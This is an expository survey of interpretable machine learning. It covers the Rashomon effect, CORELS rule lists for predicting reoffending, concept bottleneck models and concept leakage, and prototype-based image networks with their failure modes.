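To support premise 5 theoretically, Rudin argues that many data sets allow a large number of different models with about the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. If many models are accurate, some may be simple enough to understand.

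Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

*R*(*F*, θ) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ}

Here *F* is the class of models being considered, *L*(*f*) is a model's error on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the analyst will accept. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

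A large Rashomon set should contain simple models if every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where models that make similar predictions are close together. A large set may have room for several separate balls of radius δ, each containing at least one simple model. A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four simple models.

Semenova and colleagues also work out a version that needs only counting. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. A set of 526 simple models then has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the set has to contain about 5,200. They admit that the example is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random.

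The argument therefore depends on simple models lying close to the complex ones, and on models with similar predictions having similar errors. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider the first assumption reasonable, since a shallow decision tree can often approximate a deeper one. The Rashomon set must also be large when models are judged by their performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can't check this condition because they have only a sample of the data.

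Analysts can look for indirect signs instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods on the same data. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

The proofs use "simple" in a technical sense, which in the counting example means only that the model comes from a smaller class. A person may still be unable to understand such a model, so the theory gives a reason to look for an interpretable model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

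*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with identical data can have different outcomes. For example, of two 30-year-old men with two prior offences each, only one may be arrested again. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, and complex models begin to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs nearly as well as its best member. To show that the best simple model matches the best complex one, the argument still needs simple models that closely approximate the complex ones.

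The explanation also limits where premise 5 should hold. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts noisy problems with image recognition, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

### Predicting reoffending with three rules

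COMPAS became the standard example in this debate after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was racially biased. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) argues that later analyses did not support ProPublica's findings. It still criticises the use of secret commercial models in court because outsiders can't easily verify that a score used the correct information, and no independent body guarantees its accuracy or fairness.

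Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a transparent model could replace it. They used the records of 6,907 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict whether each person would be charged with a new crime within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, typically produced this list:

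1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Suppose a man is 22 and has two prior offences. Rule 1 doesn't apply at his age, but rule 2 does, so the prediction is yes, and this is the complete explanation. If one of the offences on his record belongs to someone else, his lawyer can show that the correct prediction is no. A judge can see that the list ignores the current charge, and may well object to rule 1, which predicts yes for every 19-year-old man with a clean record.

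To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested lists on each part after training them on the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0% of the time when scores of 5 or more were counted as a yes. The results for each method varied by almost two percentage points between parts, so a gap of half a point means little. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not differ significantly either. But the researchers ran most of these with default settings, and tuning might have improved them.

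The result is weaker evidence against complicated models than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS, and that its documentation suggests anyone could interpret it if the company published it. Comparing it with CORELS is therefore more relevant to secrecy than to complexity, and the comparison with random forests is the better test of premise 5. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned from records in the same county. CORELS and COMPAS were both wrong about roughly one person in three, and a clear explanation doesn't make such a prediction more reliable.

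Transparency doesn't make the prediction fair either. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues point out that black people in these data were younger on average and had longer records, with 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. They argue that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, but they don't claim that their rule lists are fair.

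The Rashomon effect appears even within this small example. In three of the ten runs, CORELS typically added a rule that predicts yes for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old man with two offences would get a no from the shorter list and a yes from the longer one. When the researchers allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found a third list with similar accuracy, which also predicts yes for him:

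1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, predict no.

Each list faithfully explains its own predictions, but not why the court should use that list instead of another. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most sensible without losing accuracy. The man in the example may disagree, since the prediction about him depends on which model they choose.

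### Accuracy on other tabular data

Tabular data has a row for each case and a column for each variable, such as age or income. Rudin and colleagues compared several methods on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. The dataset has 23 variables and records whether people defaulted on their loans. FICO had supplied it for a competition whose organisers asked for explanations of black boxes because they did not expect interpretable models to be accurate enough.

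| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

The interpretable additive risk model had the highest average, although the differences were small compared with the variation between test sets. Even simpler models did about as well. A single decision tree with seven end points and an additive model that sums a person's separate scores for 11 variables were each right about 72% of the time.

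Models with similar accuracy used the variables very differently. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's error increased. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk increased the error by 18% for boosted trees but only 1% for the additive risk model. Scrambling the share of available credit that the borrower was using increased the error of logistic regression by 23% and did not affect the additive risk model. Even a faithful explanation of one model therefore does not explain why people default. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, likewise warns that a transparent model may still rely only on correlations.

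Researchers outside Rudin's group have also found little or no loss of accuracy. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes a model that uses a separate small neural network for each variable and each selected pair of variables, then combines their results. People can plot the effect of each variable as a curve, even though they can't read the network that produces it. The model predicted insurance claims better than the alternatives in most of the paper's comparisons. Zapata Gonzalez also reports competitive accuracy for interpretable models that follow a diagram of causes and effects.

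Others doubt that this is generally true. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that models of this kind can't adequately represent many interesting real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it. Breiman also believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

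Rudin replies that Breiman was judging the trees that his own 1984 method, CART, could find. CART chooses one split at a time instead of searching for the best tree overall, a search that the computers of the time could hardly have done. She also thinks that he had only very simple models in mind, such as linear ones. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

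She adds that interpretability can improve accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The engineers could understand the models, so they helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

This evidence supports premise 5 for noisy tabular data with meaningful variables, though much of it comes from Rudin and her collaborators. It doesn't rule out a small loss of accuracy. When accuracy varies by two percentage points between test sets, an analyst could easily miss a true difference of one point. At a hospital that diagnoses 100,000 patients a year, losing one point would mean 1,000 more mistakes. Whether the hospital should accept that loss for a readable model depends on how many mistakes doctors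 could catch by reading it.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

A rule list is clearly interpretable, but a neural network with a few readable parts is harder to judge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, offers a definition that can cover such cases. The definition's five conditions apply to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of changes someone might make to the model.

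Suppose a neural network receives a photograph and calculates three numbers: one for stripes, one for hooves and a remainder for everything without a name. The model then computes

zebra score = 3 × stripes + hooves + remainder

For one photograph, the numbers are 0.8 for stripes, 0.5 for hooves and 0.4 for the remainder. The score is 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.3, and the explanation lists these three contributions.

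| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. | The model adds up these same numbers to get the score. |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change, within a stated tolerance. | Lowering stripes from 0.8 to 0.3 should lower the score by 1.5, and it does. |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for changes of this kind. | Values near 0.3 were common during training. |
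| Interpretation | The names accurately describe what the variables represent. | The number for stripes depends on stripes and nothing else. |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest. | Stripes and hooves contribute 2.9 of 3.3, or 88%. |

A probe for stripes in an ordinary network can fail the nativeness condition, because the network may never use what the probe detects. The zebra model meets this condition by construction, and the agreement is exact because its score is a sum.

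The definition requires validity as well as exact agreement. Someone could set the number for stripes to 50, and the score would rise by 147.6, exactly as the formula predicts. But if no photograph ever produced such a value, the result is not evidence of how the model treats real stripes.

The interpretation can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. If the number for stripes also rises when there is grass in the photograph, lowering it by 0.5 still lowers the score by 1.5, but the explanation attributes to stripes an effect that is partly due to grass. This is called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender.

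Two of the conditions depend on thresholds that someone has to choose. This explanation, with 88% coverage, passes if the threshold is 80% and fails if it is 90%. A developer who sets the threshold at 10% could call a model interpretable even if the remainder determines most of its output.

A model can meet all five conditions and still be largely opaque. The explanation shows that stripes contributed 2.4 to the score, but not why the network calculated 0.8 for stripes from the pixels, a calculation that may involve millions of weights. Guide Labs says a model meeting its definition will answer particular questions reliably but won't necessarily be understandable. Madsen and colleagues criticise this partial interpretability in many models designed to be interpretable.

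The rule list for predicting reoffending doesn't have this problem because its inputs are age, sex and prior offences, which people can check without a neural network.

### Large models and simplified explanations

None of the five conditions limits how long an explanation can be. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has objected that a model is not interpretable just because it is a rule list or a linear model. Nobody can understand a list of 5,000 rules or a sum with 5,000 weights as a whole, even though each rule or weight is easy to read on its own.

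*No silver bullet* goes further and argues that people can't reliably find concise reasons by reading a model, even one usually considered interpretable. For example, suppose the list for reoffending is applied to a 30-year-old man with five prior offences. A reader following the list would say that rules 1 and 2 don't apply and that he has more than three offences. But since all three rules predict yes, the five offences are enough on their own, and his age is irrelevant. In a long list or a deep tree, there may be many such unnecessary conditions. *No silver bullet* recommends computing a minimal reason instead, which is quick for decision trees and rule lists. This is a separate procedure applied after training, but it can give exact answers because the whole model is available.

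Rudin largely accepts the point about size. She cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and her methods penalise every additional rule. She also describes large models that give short explanations. For example, a bank's model might contain hundreds of reasons to refuse a loan, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts". If any one applies, the bank refuses the loan and can give that reason.

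This works for refusals but not for approvals, because the bank approves a loan only if none of the hundreds of reasons applies. Rudin assumes that nobody needs an explanation for an approval. Even for a refusal, one true reason may not be enough for the applicant to know what to change, since another reason may also apply.

A different objection is that an explanation can be useful even when it is partly false. The philosopher Will Fleisher made this argument in 2022, comparing explanations of AI models to idealisations in science. Physicists learn from assuming that a surface has no friction or that the molecules of a gas don't attract one another, although neither is true. A simplified account of a neural network might help people in the same way, even if Rudin's second premise is true.

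The comparison also shows that many post-hoc explanations lack guidance on when they fail. Physicists know roughly when a gas stops behaving like an ideal one, for example at high pressure, and can correct for it. A model that imitates a black box in 90% of cases comes with no such guidance unless someone has studied where it fails and why. The purpose also matters, because a researcher who wants to know what a network generally does can use an approximation, but a defendant needs the reason for one prediction. Rudin's suggestion to call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations leaves room for the researcher's use.

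For very large models, simplified explanations may be all that people can use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes the view that faithful explanations grow with a system's complexity until they are useless. Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough but expects researchers to find better ones. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems that people built.

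### Where no interpretable replacement is available

Rules about age and prior offences are readable because these inputs mean something on their own, unlike a single pixel. A token, the word or part of a word that a language model processes, also means little without the text around it. Even a short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless. Rudin agrees, and suggests that an interpretable image model could instead compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, as a birdwatcher might.

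This answer is less transparent than the rule list, because a network has to find and compare the parts of the photograph, and people can't read that step. The theoretical argument is also weaker here, since Rudin expects less of a Rashomon effect for images and language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* nevertheless reports that some image networks designed to reason from examples were as accurate as unconstrained ones, so the accuracy of each design has to be tested separately.

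Many organisations also rely on models they did not design and can't easily replace. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that her solution comes from a time when people could choose between a black box and an interpretable model. A public office that uses a language model to read letters and draft replies can't replace it with a decision tree. Madsen and colleagues add that companies often lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, so they use general-purpose networks even for insurance and lending.

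Rudin proposes changing the incentives. Governments could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule could work for a narrow task such as predicting reoffending, where the alternatives are easy to compare, but would not help someone find out why a language model gave a particular answer.

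Leonelli proposes a compromise for decisions such as who is eligible for benefits. A language model would read the documents and extract facts such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would then do the reasoning. An applicant could challenge a particular variable or connection. But the language model could still misread a document, and Leonelli considers the translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of the design.

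Even when a good interpretable model exists, it can be hard to find. The number of possible rule lists grows so quickly with their length that trying them all soon becomes impractical. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to five rules for the Broward County data would take nine hours, and that checking every list of up to ten would take 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work by discarding unfinished lists that can't become the best one. It gives each list a score, where lower is better, equal to its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty of, for example, 0.005 per rule. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.350. If the first three rules of another list already misclassify 34% of people, that list will score at least 0.340 + 0.015 = 0.355, whatever rules follow. CORELS can therefore reject every list that starts with those three rules. With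 this and similar shortcuts, it took about 36 seconds to find the best list for the Broward County data and prove that no better one existed.

That proof covers only lists built from the roughly 122 conditions that the researchers supplied. A better list might use a condition they left out, and a different kind of model might be more accurate. The search also slows down when a lower penalty per rule allows longer lists. On data about police searches in New York, reducing the penalty from 0.01 to 0.0025 increased average running time from 70 seconds to 1,600 seconds.

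Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra computing and expert time. This is a good reason to search for an interpretable model before settling for a black box. But the search may fail because no accurate interpretable model exists or because the analyst chose the wrong kind of model, and usually nobody can tell which.

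## Concept bottlenecks and prototypes in image models

An interpretable image model must first turn pixels into something a person can read. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses named concepts, such as "yellow belly", while a prototype network uses similarities to pieces of training photographs. In both designs the prediction depends only on these intermediate values, but an ordinary neural network still calculates them.

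### Predicting the concepts first

Early models that predicted named attributes before predicting a class lost ground when ordinary neural networks became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea by building it into such networks. Their model has two functions. Here *g* turns a photograph *x* into concept predictions *ĉ*, and *f* turns those predictions into an answer *ŷ*:

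*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Developers can turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept. They need training photographs labeled with both the concepts and the answer, but the finished model needs only a photograph.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures errors in the concept predictions, and the task loss measures errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

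- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and separately fits *f* to the answers, using the true concept labels as its input. The finished model then gives *f* the predictions from *g* instead.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* using the predictions from *g*.
- Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

Joint training with λ close to zero produces an ordinary network whose units may not represent the concepts they are named after. When λ is very large, joint training becomes equivalent to sequential training.

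The researchers tested the models on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For the x-rays, the model predicted ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then graded arthritis on a four-level scale. For the birds, it predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes and then the species. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error in the grade, so lower is better.

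| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Independent training | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. To measure the ordinary network's concept accuracy, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to its activations after training, as an analyst would to find a CAV. These classifiers identified the concepts less accurately than the networks trained to predict them.

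Recent models no longer need people to label the concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model list concepts for each class and an object detector find them in the training photographs. They left the vision-language model CLIP unchanged and trained only concept layers on top of it. At most five concepts contribute to each prediction. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many classes, their model was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.9% for CLIP with a linear classifier. The gap was 0.5 percentage points on the ten simple classes of CIFAR-10 but 9.5 points on the bird species (75.0% and 84.5%). Across seven datasets, the gap averaged 3.9 points.

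Readable models thus lose the most accuracy where classes differ in small details that the concept list may not cover. The loss was larger still when Shi and colleagues used a general list of 15,000 concepts and no training photographs of the birds. Their model's accuracy was 36.3%, against 62.3% for CLIP. These comparisons probably understate the loss, because retraining all of CLIP for each task might have made the ordinary model more accurate.

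### Correcting a concept

A user can change a concept prediction and see how the model's final prediction changes. Suppose a model calculates the severity of arthritis as 0.6 times joint narrowing plus 0.4 times bone spurs. It predicts 3 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the severity is 2.6. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur value to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.8. The correction changes the model's prediction, but it is not evidence of whether removing a real spur would help the patient.

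Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with the true labels, which assumes that users never make mistakes. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. When the researchers trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its concept predictions with the correct values slightly increased the error. The x-ray models also used a small three-layer neural network for *f*, the step from concepts to grade. A radiologist would find a weighted sum easier to read, but corrections were less effective with one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

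Shi and colleagues tested corrections on a larger scale by raising the scores of concepts that their labels marked as present. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. With shuffled labels, it was 81.1%, so the improvement depended on raising the right scores. But during training, their detector searched each photograph only for concepts listed for its true class. If they labelled the test photographs in the same way, the corrections partly revealed the true class, and the shuffled control doesn't rule this out.

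### Information that the name does not describe

Suppose two bird species both have yellow bellies, but the model gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, perhaps because one usually sits among leaves. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.8 can tell the species apart using information in the score other than whether the belly is yellow. This is called concept leakage, and measuring concept accuracy would not reveal it, because both scores round to "present", which is correct for both species.

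Leakage can also make a truthful correction harmful. A user looking at the second bird confirms that its belly is yellow and raises the score from 0.7 to 1. The score is now above 0.8, so the model changes its answer to the wrong species.

Leakage happens in sequential training as well as in joint training, where the task loss rewards *g* for passing on anything useful. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained *g* to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones using only those predictions.

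The true concept labels are "no" for every image, so they would allow only 50% accuracy. The model reached 69%, even though *g* had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. The useful information was a by-product of the concept scores. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reflects the image's shape. A nine, for example, may look slightly more like a four than a zero does.

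In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. Their jointly trained model had two named concepts, which were the signs of two of the numbers. When those signs agree, they determine the answer; otherwise, it depends on the third number. The two signs alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, but the model exceeded 90% because its concept scores also carried information about the third sign.

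The digit experiment shows that a concept score can help with a task even when the concept itself does not. A doctor who sees that a model predicts Parkinson's disease well from "increased tremors" might therefore wrongly conclude that tremors are strongly associated with the disease in those patients.

### Looking in the wrong place

A concept's score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. For "red tail", this would be the tail. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the concept's score.

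The researchers began with artificial pictures of one to eight shapes in fixed places, each independently a triangle or a square. Every model learned all the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes shifted the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

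This test allows any change outside the region, including changes that would never occur in a real picture, so failing it doesn't prove that a model normally uses the other shapes. Blacking out parts of real photographs is closer to ordinary use. In the bird photographs, blacking out the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, hiding the tail didn't change the model's prediction of its colour. In photographs of everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

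The bird labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues had cleaned them by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species from the bird's head can predict the tail colour without using the tail. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that if a concept is strongly correlated with enough others, a model can predict it accurately from those others alone.

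The researchers compared predictions for pictures that shared a concept but differed in other ways. More varied training data made these predictions more consistent. Training on half of the available concept combinations reduced the largest differences to 0.06 for the artificial pictures and 0.14 for the photographs. Stopping early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered pictures helped less. None of these methods brought the largest difference below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

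Newer designs represent each concept by a list of numbers or by a probability distribution. On the artificial pictures, they reduced the worst-case shift from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. On everyday scenes, the probabilistic design's score for a concept changed by 0.024 when the relevant object was hidden and by 0.008 when an unrelated one was. A score for "bowl" that changes by only 0.024 when the bowl is hidden can hardly depend on seeing the bowl, though Raman and colleagues count the wider relative gap between the two changes as an improvement.

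### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before calculating the answer. Both yellow-bellied species then get a 1, and the classifier can't use the difference between their scores. But many rounded scores can still carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with meaningless concepts, each defined by a random boundary through the space of digit images. A model using 100 of these concepts distinguished odd digits from even ones with 92.4% accuracy when the scores were graded and 78.3% when they were rounded. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, reverse this finding and say that rounded concepts leak more.

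Independent training prevents *f* from learning a cut-off such as 0.8, because *f* trains only on true labels of 0 and 1. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, it also made corrections more effective, at least when they replaced all the concepts. However, it lowered bird accuracy by 4.1 percentage points compared with joint training, and slightly increased the error on the x-rays. It also can't supply information that the concept list lacks.

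Some designers therefore add channels for information that the named concepts don't cover. One kind of channel runs directly from the photograph to the answer. Koh and colleagues point out that a user can then no longer correct a concept cleanly, because the direct channel may carry the same concept. Another kind consists of unnamed units added to the bottleneck, meant to capture what the named ones miss. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the experiment with three numbers, the extra unit didn't reliably represent the missing sign, and the named units still carried information about it. In a separate test, forcing the units to be uncorrelated didn't solve the problem, since uncorrelated scores can still contain information about each other.

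An information penalty addresses the leakage more directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but never requires it to contain nothing else. Their version adds a third loss:

total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × information penalty

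For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty applies to the unit's value before the model converts it into a probability. It grows with the squared distance between that value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to values of about 2.2 and 0.85, whose squared distances from 3 are about 0.64 and 4.6. The penalty pushes both values towards 3, which shrinks the difference between the species. The method also adds random noise to the values, which blurs any small remaining difference.

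Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some known properties out of the concept list and training separate networks to predict them, with and without access to the model's units. The "leaked" columns give the share of uncertainty about the missing properties that the units removed, beyond what the named concepts explained. MPI3D contains pictures of simple objects, and the task was to identify their shape. In the row for rounded concepts, *f* receives only rounded predictions, but the leakage figures describe the units before rounding.

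| Model | MPI3D leaked | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leaked | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leaked | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Rounded concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
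| High penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the named concepts contain little information about an object's shape. The ordinary bottleneck's 99.9% accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on leaked information, and it fell sharply when either rounding or a high penalty blocked the leakage. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers, leaked even more than the ordinary network on this task, at 43.2%.

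Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy isn't a defect here, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. That describes the model fairly, but its users still have to deal with the extra errors. On the bird images, a high penalty lowered accuracy by about four points and removed only about a third of the measured leakage. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by more than three points and removed almost no leakage, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of cleaning up varied photographs. A low penalty reduced both accuracy and leakage only slightly on these two datasets.

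The penalty did make corrections more reliable. In ordinary CBMs, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. Low and medium penalties gave the best results when users corrected some but not all of the concepts. On an animal dataset where every model leaked very little, the designs responded almost equally well to corrections.

### Comparing parts of a photograph

Rudin helped to build the kind of image model she had suggested, which compares parts of a photograph with typical examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which learns its examples from photographs labelled only by species. It needs no list of concepts and no labels for parts of the bird. The finished network classifies a photograph in four steps:

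1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with a list of activations.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is a list of activations that belongs to a patch of some training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by weights and adds the results. The species with the highest total is the answer.

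The similarity depends on the squared distance *d*² between a cell's activations and the prototype's:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The small number ε keeps the result finite when the two are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7.

The bird network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Training moves parts of each photograph closer to prototypes of its own species and further from those of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people have a real picture to look at. Finally, they refit the weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a woodpecker because it is not a gull".

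In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototypical head, and its wing had one of 4.4 to a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 to the score for that species. The explanation shows where the network found evidence and, unlike a heat map alone, what it compared that evidence with.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the original network on cropped bird photographs. The ProtoPNet version was more accurate for two of the networks, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate for the other four, by up to 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. The combined model still adds up similarities to prototypes, but a reader has three times as many prototypes to examine.

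### When similar patches do not look similar

The explanation makes sense only if patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the network can match patches that look different to people, and whether it can fail to match patches that look the same.

They first added noise to bird photographs, too faint for a person to notice and chosen to make a prototype match the wrong place. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the belly in the altered one, with even higher similarity. The network still named the right species. The researchers tried to shift the match for any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

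Such noise doesn't occur by chance, so their other experiment used ordinary image compression. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if a dataset combined pictures from different sources. The compression was barely visible, but removing it from test photographs greatly reduced the similarities between patches and prototypes. Accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs with the same compression pattern as the training set, but 45–50% on the original photographs. The network had learned to recognise species partly by compression, but its explanations showed heads and wings.

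The remedy for the noise attack lowers accuracy far more than the remedy for the compression problem. Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% in one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% in the other. For the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed half of the training photographs, regardless of species. Accuracy on original photographs was then 76–78%, about the same as for networks trained without compression. The similarities became much less erratic, though not entirely stable. This remedy works only if the developers already know which irrelevant difference to look for.

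Later designs have tried to make the prototypes easier to understand. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on such models and describe several repairs:

- ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, which reduces the number of near-duplicates.
- PIP-Net learns prototypes that better match what people see as one part, and can decline to answer if it finds no confident match.
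- Some models show several patches for each prototype, so that a person can look for what they have in common.
- LucidPPN reports the role of colour separately.

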